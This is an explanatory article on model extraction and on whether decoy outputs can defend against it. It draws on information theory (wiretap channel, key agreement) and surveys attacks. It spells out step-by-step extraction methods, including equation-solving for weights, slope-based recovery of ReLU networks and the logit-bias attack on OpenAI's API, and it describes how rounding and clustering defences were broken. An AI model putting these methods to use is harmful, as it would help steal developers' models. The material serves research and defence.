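# Can decoy outputs protect an AI model from being copied through its own query interface?

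## Model weights, query access and decoy outputs

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can query it but has no access to its files. Companies that spend heavily on training a model usually keep it on their own servers and sell its answers. Each answer reveals a little about the model, so a customer who records enough of them can work out part of it or train a rival. One proposed defence is for the company to mix in decoys, which are outputs that are false, slightly altered or secretly marked, in the hope that a copy built from them will be faulty or at least recognisable. Whether decoys can protect a model depends a good deal on what the copier wants and on whether anything distinguishes the copier from an honest customer.

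### Weights and the query interface

The models in question are neural networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of numbers called weights, adds constants called biases, and puts the results through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit the examples, and their final values determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts weights and biases together as parameters, but people commonly call them all weights.

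Training accounts for much of the cost of an AI model, which makes copying one look attractive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, give the example of Llama 3 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, which took 30.84 million processor-hours to train on up to 16,000 chips.

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one piece of software sends requests to another. When a company offers a model through an API, the customer's program sends an input (a query) and gets an output back, while the weights stay on the company's machines. APIs differ in how much the output reveals. For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five levels of access. The most restrictive returns only the top label, such as "cat". The next three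 add the model's confidence in that label, in the top few labels, or in all labels. The least restrictive returns the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its confidences.

A formula called softmax converts logits to confidences by raising *e* to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all so that the confidences add up to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a picture logits of 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for dog. Softmax turns these into confidences of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A caller who gets the confidences instead of only the label "cat" also learns that the model rated fox as more likely than dog. Thousands of such hints make a copy much easier to train.

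A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some APIs return the tokens' probabilities along with the text, though many providers have restricted this because it helps people copy the model (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026). Recent models also produce a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text written before the final answer, which is more valuable for copying. Training a copy on traces can teach it how to break a problem down as well as what to answer, which is why the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes them as a prime target in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Most providers now withhold the full trace. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models return a summary of it with the complete final answer, according to Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues in *Distillation Defenses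 Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

On the input side, some APIs let the caller write the opening words of the model's reply, a feature called prefill. Libon and colleagues note that DeepSeek offers it, and Anthropic removed it from its Claude models starting with Opus 4.6. Providers can revise all of these design decisions.

### What the copier may want

Extraction means using query access to recover a model's weights or to reproduce its behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an attempt to learn about the model's architecture and parameters. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it by behaviour. In the survey's account, the attacker chooses inputs x₁ to x_N, where N cannot exceed a query budget (the total number of calls the attacker can make), and records the target model's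 output f(x) for each one. The attacker then trains a second model, g, to minimise the gap between g(x) and f(x) on the recorded pairs. This procedure does not require g to resemble f in architecture or parameters.

No number of queries can reveal the exact weights of a ReLU network, because networks with different weights can behave identically. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 3 and applies ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the result by 2. An input of 5 gives 15 and then 30. If the 3 becomes 6 and the 2 becomes 1, the same input gives 30 and then 30 again, and a negative input gives zero in both versions. Any positive factor works in place of the doubling, and the neurons within a layer can also be reordered without changing the output, so every network has infinitely many equivalents. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an outsider can at best find one of these equivalents.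 They did so for small two-layer networks, using logits returned at high numerical precision. Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for language models with billions of parameters, although attackers can recover parts.

**An attacker may want a model that agrees with the original on nearly every input.** Jagielski and colleagues call this agreement fidelity, and measure it as the probability that the copy and the original assign the same label to an input drawn from whatever population the attacker cares about. If the two agree on every possible input, they are "functionally equivalent". NIST uses that phrase more loosely, for a copy with similar performance. Some attackers want a faithful copy because it repeats the original's mistakes. They can search the copy at leisure for inputs that fool it, then try those inputs on the original.

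High fidelity is hard to reach by training. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on labels it had produced. Even when a copy started from the same random numbers as the original and saw its data in the same order, the two agreed on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of inputs made of pure random noise. Training involves enough randomness, including in how the chips behave, that a second run produces a slightly different model.

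**A model that is merely as capable** is the easiest kind of copy to make, because it only has to do the job about as well as the original and may make different mistakes, or fewer. The same researchers needed only 250 queries to copy a classifier that read house numbers from photographs with 97.4% accuracy, and their copy scored 95.8%. They had an advantage because they already held the original's training pictures and lacked only the labels, but collecting pictures often costs less than labelling them.

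The main way to produce an equally capable language model is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Most distillation is legitimate. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and they can also use the teacher's internal activity. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an unauthorised copier has only the outputs. The copier collects prompts, records the teacher's replies, and trains the student to produce similar replies to similar prompts.

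Distillation transfers the teacher's behaviour to the student but never yields the teacher's weights. Javaheri and colleagues, for example, distilled a Qwen-family model with 14 billion parameters into a Llama-family model with 3 billion. The teacher's weights would not fit in the student, which is less than a quarter of the teacher's size and uses a different developer's design.

"Protecting the weights" is therefore an ambiguous aim. It can mean preventing theft of the file, which is ordinary computer security and has little to do with what the API returns. It can also mean stopping outsiders from calculating the weights from the model's answers. Often, though, people who use the phrase are worried that a competitor will end up with an equally good model, which can happen even if the weights stay secret. A defence that achieves one of these aims may do nothing for another.

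### Decoy outputs and three ways to use them

Let x be the query and y = f(x) the model's unaltered output. A defended model returns D(y, x, h) to the caller instead of y, where D is the defender's rule for altering outputs and h is whatever the defender knows about the caller, such as account, payment details, network address and past queries. The output is a decoy if D falsifies, alters or marks it to mislead, spoil or expose a copy.

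Bans, refusals and query limits fall outside this definition because they withhold answers rather than alter them. Summaries of reasoning traces are a borderline case. Libon and colleagues class them with altered outputs because they change what a copier can collect, but an accurate summary doesn't mislead anyone.

The simplest rule ignores h and sends decoys to everyone. *ADS-C* (2026) applies this rule to classifiers, changing the probabilities that the API returns but never the top label. It is based on the assumption that an attacker's queries look just like ordinary ones, so trying to pick out the attacker would be useless. The defence removes only the extra help that probabilities give, so a copier who trains on labels alone gets exactly what an undefended API would have supplied.

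For language models, *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes universal alteration in terms of two versions of the same teacher. The reference teacher is the model as trained, and the released teacher is the one the public gets. The provider may shift the released teacher away from the reference, toward outputs that would teach a student less, but only within a fixed limit. The limit exists because every customer uses the released version and is affected by any loss in quality.

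One way to avoid that drawback is to send decoys only to suspected copiers. In *Caliber*, the provider adds random noise to the scores it returns to flagged accounts and gives all other accounts the true scores. The scheme depends on how well the provider can flag copiers, and Wang and colleagues say that a provider cannot reliably tell extraction from heavy legitimate use, because the volumes and kinds of query overlap. They argue that mistakes do less harm than they would with bans. A wrongly flagged customer gets worse scores but keeps the account, so the provider can flag accounts more readily than it could ban them. That is a reasonable trade for the provider, but it may not be for wrongly flagged customers, who have no way of knowing that their scores are noisy.

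A third use of decoys is to put a mark in the outputs that the defender can later look for in a suspected copy. Libon and colleagues describe statistical watermarks, which are faint patterns in the text that a reader would not notice but a test can detect. The defender can mark the outputs sent to everyone or only those sent to suspects. The mark is not meant to weaken the copy, so the copier may well end up with a good model, but if the mark survives training, the defender will have evidence of where that model came from.

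### Identical access

Suppose a tutoring company sends a language model 10,000 mathematics questions and asks for worked solutions to show its pupils. A copier sends the same questions and request, but will use the solutions to train a student model. Neither has special privileges, and both receive the outputs f(x₁), f(x₂) and so on. The wording may differ because language models choose their words partly at random, but any given solution to a question is equally likely to go to either of them. The attacker therefore has identical access, meaning that it can send the same queries as a legitimate user and sees the same answers, apart from this random variation.

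If the provider falsifies 500 of the solutions without regard to who is asking, the copier trains on 500 errors and the tutoring company teaches 500 errors to children. The company can check the solutions and ask again when one looks wrong, but so can the copier. Libon and colleagues make this point about query budgets, arguing that an attacker on the same interface has no reason to ask fewer questions than a legitimate user would. Omitting information has the same problem. In an example from Javaheri and colleagues, a researcher wants a proof for their work and an attacker wants it as training data, and deleting steps from the proof harms both.

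The wiretap theorem, a result in information theory, concerns a sender whose messages reach both the intended receiver and an eavesdropper. If the tutoring company and the copier have identical access to the model, their situation resembles the case in which the receiver and the eavesdropper hear the same signal. A defender therefore needs some difference between the company and the copier, or in what the same answers do for each of them, and there are several candidates.

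The number of questions may distinguish the company from the copier, since the company might stop at 10,000 while the copier asks a million, perhaps through many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations as the sign of a copying campaign when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target the same narrow skill.

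Identity is another candidate. The provider sees account names, network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and h includes all of these along with the volume. An identity check might show that one caller is a registered tutoring business and the other is a rival laboratory, or a reseller acting for one.

The pupils and the copier also differ in purpose. Pupils read the solutions, whereas the copier trains a model on them, and some alterations might affect the training but not the reader. A solution could be correct and clear to a fourteen-year-old and still be poor training data for a student model. However, the query does not show how the answer will be used, and that use begins only after the provider has sent it.

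The last difference is between what the provider knows and what everyone else knows. The rule D can contain a secret, such as the key to a watermark or the list of altered answers. In the example, the provider knows which 500 of the 10,000 solutions it falsified and has told neither the tutoring company nor the copier.

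## The wiretap theorem and the case of identical channels

In the tutoring example, the provider wants to send answers that are useful to the company but useless to the copier. Engineers met a similar problem on telephone and radio links, where someone may be listening in. In *The Wire-Tap Channel*, Wyner (1975) considered a sender whose signal reaches the intended receiver through one channel and a wiretapper through another. He asked how to encode data so that the receiver gets it almost without error while the wiretapper learns as little as possible. He found that the sender and receiver can communicate in near-perfect secrecy without sharing a password or key, provided that the wiretapper's signal is worse than the receiver's.

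### Sender, receiver and eavesdropper

The sender has a message M and encodes it as a string of symbols, X, using the channel once for each symbol. Noise changes some symbols on the way. The receiver sees a string Y and decodes it into a guess at M, while the eavesdropper sees a string Z. Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy, in *Semantic Security for the Wiretap Channel*, stress that the model uses no secret key and puts no limit on the eavesdropper's computing power. Wyner's eavesdropper also has the code book, which lists the strings the sender might transmit and what each one means. All the secrecy must therefore come from the difference between Y and Z.

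Information theory measures in bits what the eavesdropper learns. The entropy H(M) is the average number of bits needed to write M down, and H(M|Z) is the average number still needed by someone who has seen Z. The difference, I(M;Z) = H(M) − H(M|Z), is the mutual information between M and Z. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A witness who reports the result correctly 89% of the time cuts the uncertainty to about 0.5 bits, so the mutual information between the toss and the report is also about 0.5 bits.

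The secrecy capacity, C, is the highest rate, in message bits per use of the channel, at which the receiver can decode with almost no errors while the eavesdropper learns essentially nothing. Theorists have tightened the meaning of "essentially nothing". Wyner required only that the leak per message bit shrink to zero as messages get longer. A leak that grows with the square root of the message's length meets this requirement, so a million-bit message could leak a thousand bits. Later authors required the total leak to vanish, but they assumed that every message was equally likely, which Bellare and colleagues consider unrealistic because real messages are things like files and votes. Their definition covers messages of any kind. They prove it equivalent to semantic security, the usual standard in cryptography, under which seeing Z gives practically no help in working out any fact about M.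 For a broad class of channels, the secrecy capacity stays the same under this stricter definition.

### The formula

In Wyner's model the eavesdropper gets a degraded copy of the receiver's signal. Csiszár and Körner (1978) extended the theory to any two channels that share an input, and their work gives the general formula:

C = max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Z)]

X, Y and Z now stand for single symbols. The sender transmits X, the receiver gets Y and the eavesdropper gets Z. The sender first chooses a symbol V and then uses it to generate X, possibly with some extra randomness. V affects Y and Z only through X. I(V;Y) is the information about V that reaches the receiver in one use of the channel, and I(V;Z) is the information about V that reaches the eavesdropper. "Max" means that the sender picks the distribution of V and the way of generating X from V that make the difference largest. The maximum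 is never negative, because always picking the same V makes both terms zero.

V is in the formula because a sender can sometimes gain by adding noise on purpose, if the noise hurts the eavesdropper more than the receiver. When the receiver's channel is at least as informative as the eavesdropper's for every possible V, extra noise doesn't help and the sender can set V equal to X. When the channels are symmetric, meaning that noise affects all input symbols alike, and the receiver has the better one, *On a special class of broadcast channels with confidential messages* shows that the secrecy capacity is the receiver's ordinary capacity minus the eavesdropper's. Ordinary capacity is the highest rate of reliable communication without a secrecy requirement. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman, in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel*, derived the same formula for continuous signals with bell-curve noise,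 a common model of radio.

### Random binning

The sender achieves this secrecy by mixing random material into the transmission. Suppose that the receiver has a perfect line, while noise flips 11% of the bits that reach the eavesdropper. If the sender transmits a one-bit message directly, the eavesdropper gets it right 89% of the time. The sender can instead transmit 20 random bits, chosen so that the number of ones is even if the message is 0 and odd if it is 1. The receiver recovers the message by counting the ones. The eavesdropper can also count them, but gets the right answer only when noise has flipped an even number of bits, which happens 50.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

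Each message has 524,288 possible strings, and the sender picks one at random. This scheme is secure but takes 20 uses of the channel to send one bit. The secrecy capacity of this pair of channels is about 0.5, so a good code could send nearly ten bits per 20 uses if the messages were long enough.

The general method is random binning. The sender and receiver agree on a large codebook and sort its strings (codewords) into bins, one for each message. To send a message, the sender transmits a random codeword from that message's bin. TU Berlin's *The Wiretap Channel*, an online textbook, describes an older use of binning in data compression, where many inputs share a bin and the receiver uses background knowledge to identify which one the sender had.

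The size of the bins makes the method secure. The sender adds just enough randomness to use up the capacity of the eavesdropper's channel. Merhav (2006), in *Shannon's Secrecy System With Informed Receivers and its Application to Systematic Coding*, explains that the eavesdropper can decode only the bits of the random choice, which are irrelevant to the message. These random bits are a kind of mathematical decoy. They work even though the eavesdropper knows the whole code book, and the sender never has to tell the receiver what the random choice was.

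For a numerical example, suppose that noise flips 5% of the receiver's bits and 11% of the eavesdropper's. A binary channel that flips a fraction p of its bits has a capacity of 1 − h(p), where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The value of h is about 0.286 at 5% and 0.500 at 11%, so the capacities are about 0.714 and 0.500, and the secrecy capacity is about 0.21 bits per use. In 1,000 uses the receiver can decode about 714 bits. The sender sets 500 of them at random and uses the other 214 for the message. This gives 2²¹⁴ bins, each with 2⁵⁰⁰ codewords. The receiver decodes all 714 bits and discards the random ones.

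If the eavesdropper's error rate also falls to 5%, the sender needs 714 random bits to fill the eavesdropper's channel, which leaves no room for the message. A better error-correcting code doesn't help because error correction reduces the eavesdropper's noise too, as Bellare and colleagues warn.

### When the eavesdropper sees what the receiver sees

If the eavesdropper sees exactly what the receiver sees, then Z = Y. The two terms in the formula are therefore equal for every V, so C is zero.

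A more direct argument uses the receiver's procedure g, which turns Y into a message and fails with a small probability ε. Everything about the code is public, so the eavesdropper knows g and can apply it to Z. Since Z = Y, the eavesdropper gets the right message whenever the receiver does.

By Fano's inequality, the eavesdropper's remaining uncertainty about an m-bit message, H(M|Z), is at most h(ε) + εm, where ε is the receiver's error probability. If the message has 1,000 random bits and the receiver fails 1% of the time, the eavesdropper has at most about 10 bits of uncertainty and has learned at least 989. Identical channels therefore rule out even modest secrecy for anything the receiver reliably decodes.

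The secrecy capacity is also zero if noise affects the two channels separately but at the same rate. Y and Z will differ in places, but g will succeed on Z as often as on Y. This case is closer to a language model that words its answers partly at random.

The argument covers every possible code, including those not yet invented. The theory allows the eavesdropper unlimited computing power, but the argument doesn't require it, because the eavesdropper can run the receiver's own program with the same amount of computation.

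### What brings secrecy back

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that g needs only Y. If the receiver's procedure also uses a secret key, the eavesdropper can't run it. The simplest such scheme is the one-time pad, in which the key is a random string as long as the message. The sender flips each message bit wherever the key has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back. The eavesdropper sees a string that could have come from any message. Liang, Poor and Shamai (2008), in *Information Theoretic Security*, recount Claude Shannon's proof that perfect secrecy in such a system requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so the key can't be much shorter than the message.

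Ordinary background knowledge can partly replace a secret key. Suppose the sender holds the three bits 101 and the receiver has an out-of-date copy that differs in at most one place, say 100. The sender publicly announces that the first bit differs from the second and the second from the third. Only 101 and 010 fit. The receiver picks 101, because 010 differs from the old copy in two places. An eavesdropper with no copy can't tell which is right, so one bit stays secret although everyone heard the same announcement. Merhav calls this "inherent secrecy" and shows that it arises whenever the legitimate receiver's background information is better than the wiretapper's, even if both hear the transmission perfectly.

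A third party can also help. Loyka and Merhav (2024), in *The Secrecy Capacity of the Wiretap Channel With Additive Noise and Rate-Limited Help*, add a helper who observes the noise on the receiver's channel and describes it to the receiver, who then subtracts it. If the helper sends R bits of description per use of the channel, the secrecy capacity generally rises by R. It rises just as much if the eavesdropper hears the description, because the eavesdropper's signal has different noise, which the description doesn't help remove. Loyka and Merhav compare the help to a public key for a lock that only the receiver has.

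When Z = Y, however, the eavesdropper receives exactly what the intended receiver does, and public help is worthless. Help that the eavesdropper can't hear still adds R, but it serves much the same purpose as a shared key. In the theorem, even the slightest difference in noise between the two channels restores the full benefit of public help. The helper achieves this by describing the noise in fine detail during short bursts. If help averages 1 bit per use, concentrating it in 1% of the uses allows 100 bits for each symbol described. Real instruments have limited precision, so a slight difference is probably worth much less in practice.

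The sender and receiver can also try to create a key by talking in public. *Secret key agreement by public discussion from common information* (Maurer, 1993) poses this problem. The sender, the receiver and an enemy already hold correlated data X, Y and Z, respectively, and the enemy hears every message the other two exchange.

This can work even if the enemy starts with better data. Suppose the sender has a long string of random bits, the receiver has a copy with 20% of the bits wrong, and the enemy has a copy with only 10% wrong, where the two sets of errors are independent. The sender secretly picks a bit, takes the next five bits of the string, flips all five if the secret bit is 1, and announces the result. The receiver compares the announcement with their own copy of those five bits. If all five match, the secret bit is probably 0, and if all five differ, it is probably 1. If only some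 match, the receiver says so and both sides discard the block.

The receiver keeps about a third of the blocks and is wrong about the secret bit in only 0.1% of those. The enemy's best strategy is a majority vote over the five bits, which is wrong 0.9% of the time. The receiver is now more accurate than the enemy because it keeps only the blocks that probably reached it without errors, and the enemy's copies of those blocks are no more accurate than usual. Further steps can turn this advantage into a key about which the enemy knows almost nothing.

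If Z = Y, the enemy decodes every block the receiver keeps exactly as the receiver does. More generally, no discussion can produce key bits at a rate above I(X;Y|Z), the information that X and Y share beyond what Z already provides. This limit follows from the bounds in Renner and Wolf's *New Bounds in Secret-Key Agreement*. When Z = Y, knowing Z means knowing Y, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0 and no amount of discussion can produce a key. If the enemy's copy were instead equally noisy, with 20% errors but in different places, the enemy's majority vote would be wrong in about 6% of the kept blocks, and the receiver would still make fewer errors.

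Public discussion also requires authentication, which matters a good deal for AI models. In Renner and Wolf's definition, everyone can hear the messages, but each side must be sure that the messages it receives come from the other. Otherwise the enemy could pose as the receiver, take part in the discussion and obtain the key.

### The customer as adversary

A copier can open an API account without impersonating anyone, and the provider answers them over an encrypted connection just as it answers every other customer. If the provider gives each customer a key, the copier gets one too. Keys, secret help and authenticated discussion can restore secrecy only if the provider already knows whom to trust.

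The analogy also has a deeper flaw. The wiretap model concerns a message that the receiver should get and the eavesdropper shouldn't, and a query interface has no such message. The provider has agreed to send the model's answers to both the tutoring company and the copier, and it wants to keep the weights secret from both.

That problem is easier in one respect, because nobody has to be able to decode the secret. A provider could protect its weights perfectly by sending the same reply to every query, but that reply would be useless to customers. The difficulty is keeping the weights secret while sending answers that depend on them and are worth paying for.

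*A source coding problem for sources with additional outputs to keep secret* (Yamamoto, 1983) studies a problem of this form. A source produces two correlated outputs. The sender must deliver one to the receiver within a set error tolerance while keeping the other as secret as possible from the same receiver. *Lossless Secure Source Coding* (2015) gives an example in which a company pays a bank for some data, but the law limits how much the transmission may reveal about a related database.

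A sender has a useful answer A and a secret S, and releases an output R. Yamamoto's model limits how far R may stray from A and, within that limit, maximises H(S|R), the remaining uncertainty about the secret. In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2014) instead measure usefulness by I(A;R), the information R gives about A. Their "privacy funnel" is the release that minimises I(S;R), the information R gives about S, while keeping I(A;R) above a set level. In both models the customer and the adversary see the same R, so the outcome depends on how closely A and S are related and no longer on any difference between channels.

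A small example illustrates the trade-off. Suppose each answer is yes or no with equal odds, and the secret is another yes-or-no fact that agrees with the answer 90% of the time. The provider can release the answers unaltered, reverse some at random as decoys, or withhold some, leaving the customer to guess.

| What the provider does | Customer's error rate | Bits the customer gets per answer | Bits that leak about the secret |
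|---|---|---|---|
| Releases every answer unaltered | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Reverses 10% of answers | 10% | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Withholds 20% of answers | 10% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Withholds 47% of answers | 23% | 0.53 | 0.28 |

If the provider measures quality by the customer's error rate, decoys do better than withholding, since at 10% errors they leak 0.32 bits rather than 0.42. If it measures quality by how much information the customer gets, withholding does better, since at 0.53 bits it leaks 0.28 rather than 0.32. Both measures are reasonable, as error rate is one way to set Yamamoto's tolerance and the privacy funnel uses information. In this example, though, every release that gives the customer any information about the answer also leaks some about the secret.

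Sometimes the useful part of an output is easier to separate from the secret part. A customer who wants only a classifier's top label loses nothing if the provider falsifies the probabilities, which is the idea behind ADS-C. A defender whose only secret is the exact values of the weights may also be in a fairly good position, because one useful answer may reveal very little about them. But if the provider wants to protect the model's ability to do algebra, the useful part and the secret part are nearly the same, because a student model would learn from the same correct solution that the pupils need.

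Yamamoto's model fits this problem better than the wiretap channel does, but still only loosely. Its receiver has no control over what arrives, whereas a copier chooses the questions and can repeat them. The model also requires a probability distribution over possible secrets, and it is hard to see how a provider would get a realistic one for billions of weights. Finally, it measures information without accounting for the computation needed to use it.

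### What carries over to decoys

The direct argument for identical channels requires only that two people hold equivalent material and can run the same procedures on it, regardless of who should receive what. It therefore applies to decoys. If honest users can filter them out without the provider's help, attackers can too.

Suppose the tutoring company checks each of its 10,000 solutions by substituting the result back into the original equation, and catches 480 of the 500 false ones. The copier can run the same check and train on 9,500 correct solutions and 20 wrong ones.

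The words "with no help from the provider" cover several possible differences between the customer and the copier. The provider might give trusted customers a key that identifies the decoys, though it would first have to decide whom to trust. The company might also employ teachers who spot mistakes that no cheap program would catch, which is the kind of background knowledge in Merhav's model. A copier can hire teachers too, but having them read a million solutions costs far more than having them read the few dozen a class will use this week. The theorem does not rule out such advantages, but they come from what the customer knows or how little the customer needs, and the decoys only rely on them.

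Some alterations, such as rewritten steps that pupils can follow but that make poor training data, don't bother the customer, so there is nothing to filter. The argument still guarantees that a copier can cut each output down to the part customers rely on, such as the final result, and train on that. These alterations can therefore take away only what a copier would have gained beyond what customers use. That loss could be large for reasoning traces. It could also be large for a copier who trains on the uncut outputs, since the argument only covers what a copier could do with them.

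A secrecy capacity of zero means that the provider can't convey something to a customer while hiding it from a copier with identical access. If the customer ends up with 9,500 correct solutions, so can the copier, but neither has a model yet. The number of answers and the amount of computation needed to get from there to the weights, or to a capable student, depend on the model and the questions. The theorem therefore doesn't show that extraction is easy, or even that it is always possible.

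## What a list of questions and answers reveals about a model

How much a copier can do with correct answers depends on how precise they are and whether the copier wants the model's weights or only similar behaviour. For the simplest models, a few dozen numerical answers are enough to calculate every weight. Researchers know of no way to do this for large language models that return only text, so copiers instead train a second model, called a student, to imitate the answers. False answers disrupt the calculation of weights much more than the training of a student.

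### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Logistic regression is a common method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds the results and a bias to get a total t, and converts t into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that a caller can recover t from p, since t = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer then gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights and the unknown bias, so d + 1 answers are enough to solve for them all.

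Suppose a model has two inputs. The caller sends (0, 0) and gets 0.731, which means the total, t, is 1. Since both inputs are zero, the bias must be 1. The input (1, 0) gives 0.953, or a total of 3, so the first weight is 2. The input (0, 1) gives 0.5, or a total of 0, so the second weight is −1, and the caller has recovered the whole model in three queries.

Tramèr and colleagues copied a set of test models using 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tried. At the prices Google then charged, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of weights, so training a model on more data doesn't make it harder to copy.

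The researchers also attacked small neural networks with one hidden layer. The equations for these networks can't be solved directly, so they searched numerically for weights that fitted the answers. For a network with 2,225 unknowns, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to these equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three weakened them, but they still did far better than attacks that used only labels. Returning only labels doesn't stop the attacker either. A caller who sees only "yes" or "no" can move an input back and forth to find where the label flips. At that point t must be close to zero, which gives another equation. This took about 2,050 queries on average for the yes-or-no models, 50 times as many as with probabilities. For models with more than two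 classes, the researchers used 100 times as many.

### Recovering a small neural network

ReLU networks are harder to solve, but their outputs are made of straight pieces, with a kink wherever a neuron's weighted sum turns positive. A network with one input x and one neuron might output 2 × ReLU(3x − 6), which is flat until x reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An attacker who finds the kink at 2 knows that the bias is −2 times the input weight. The change in slope gives the product of the input and output weights, 3 × 2, but no query can determine either weight on its own.

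If the model takes several inputs, the attacker measures how the slope changes along each one. If a first-layer neuron has weights 3 and −1, the changes in slope along the two inputs will be in the ratio 3 to −1. The attacker still has to work out which side of the kink the neuron is active on. After doing this for every neuron in the first layer, the attacker can compute that layer's output for any input and start on the second layer.

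Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov developed this approach in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) by treating a network like a cipher under attack. They recovered a digit-reading network with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries and less than an hour of computing, according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025).

Progress since then has been slower than it appears from the largest reported figures. A 2024 attack reportedly recovered 1.2 million parameters, but Liu and colleagues note that it started from the absolute values of the weights and only had to find their signs. They found that, in practice, no earlier method could efficiently get past the third hidden layer. Their own attack recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. The copies' outputs were within 0.036% of the originals'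 on 73% of the input space. The attacker in these experiments knew the architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received raw outputs computed with 64-bit arithmetic.

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) describes the efficient attacks of this kind as still limited to relatively small or simple networks and high-precision arithmetic, so they do not apply to the larger 16-bit image models it studies. Commercial models also fall outside these limits. Copying a model is also difficult for attackers who see only labels. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) let their extraction program look at internal values that a real attacker would never see, yet their copies of two networks that classify photographs agreed with the originals on only 56% and 58% of inputs.

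Exact recovery is fragile because it relies on measuring slopes over very short distances. If the attacker moves an input by 0.000001 and each answer may be off by 0.0001, the estimated slope could be wrong by 200. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja found in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that rounding outputs to the nearest half-billionth or so completely stopped the 2020 attack. The rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion, which no customer would notice.

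The attacker can respond by taking longer steps. If the input moves by 0.1 instead, the same errors distort the slope by at most 0.002, provided no neuron switches on or off along the way. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Noman and colleagues recovered rounded models by measuring over longer intervals.

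Wu and colleagues broke a second defence themselves. In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) had trained networks so that pairs of neurons had similar weights, expecting each pair to switch on together and blend their changes in slope. The existing attack failed on these networks, but Wu and colleagues showed that neurons with similar weights need not switch on together. The attack was failing at a later step, where it sorted its measurements by neuron and grouped measurements from different neurons together. A better sorting rule raised recovery of the protected layer from 0% to 100% in all six small networks they tested.

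### The last layer of a language model

Language models contain parts that these methods cannot handle, and they take tokens as input, so an attacker cannot make tiny changes to an input. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) avoided these problems in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by starting from the model's last layer instead of its first.

A language model's last step multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a table of weights, W, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. In Llama 7B, h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Every list of 32,000 logits is therefore a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. An attacker who collects more than 4,096 such lists can find h by counting the independent patterns among them. The attacker can also use the patterns to recover W, except that the recovered version is multiplied by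 an unknown h-by-h table.

No commercial API returned complete lists of logits, but OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let callers add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers could give four tokens a bonus large enough to push them into the top five, then compare them with the token that would normally have come first. They repeated this with the next four, and so on through the vocabulary.

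| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave the researchers permission and confirmed that the sizes they found were correct. The researchers did not extract W from the two gpt-3.5 models, and they did not publish those models' sizes because OpenAI asked them not to.

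W is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B, it has 131 million weights, about 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it and no immediate practical use for what they had recovered. Their result still mattered because nobody had obtained precise information about the weights of a deployed language model of this kind before. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

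One defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed uses decoy weights. The provider adds extra columns to W and multiplies them by random noise, which is too weak to affect the model's predictions much but strong enough to look like real patterns. They made the smallest version of GPT-2, in which h is 768, appear to have an h of 1,024. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) explores a similar idea, altering the logits so that an attacker miscounts the patterns. Such decoys can do little harm to the service because customers have no use for h.

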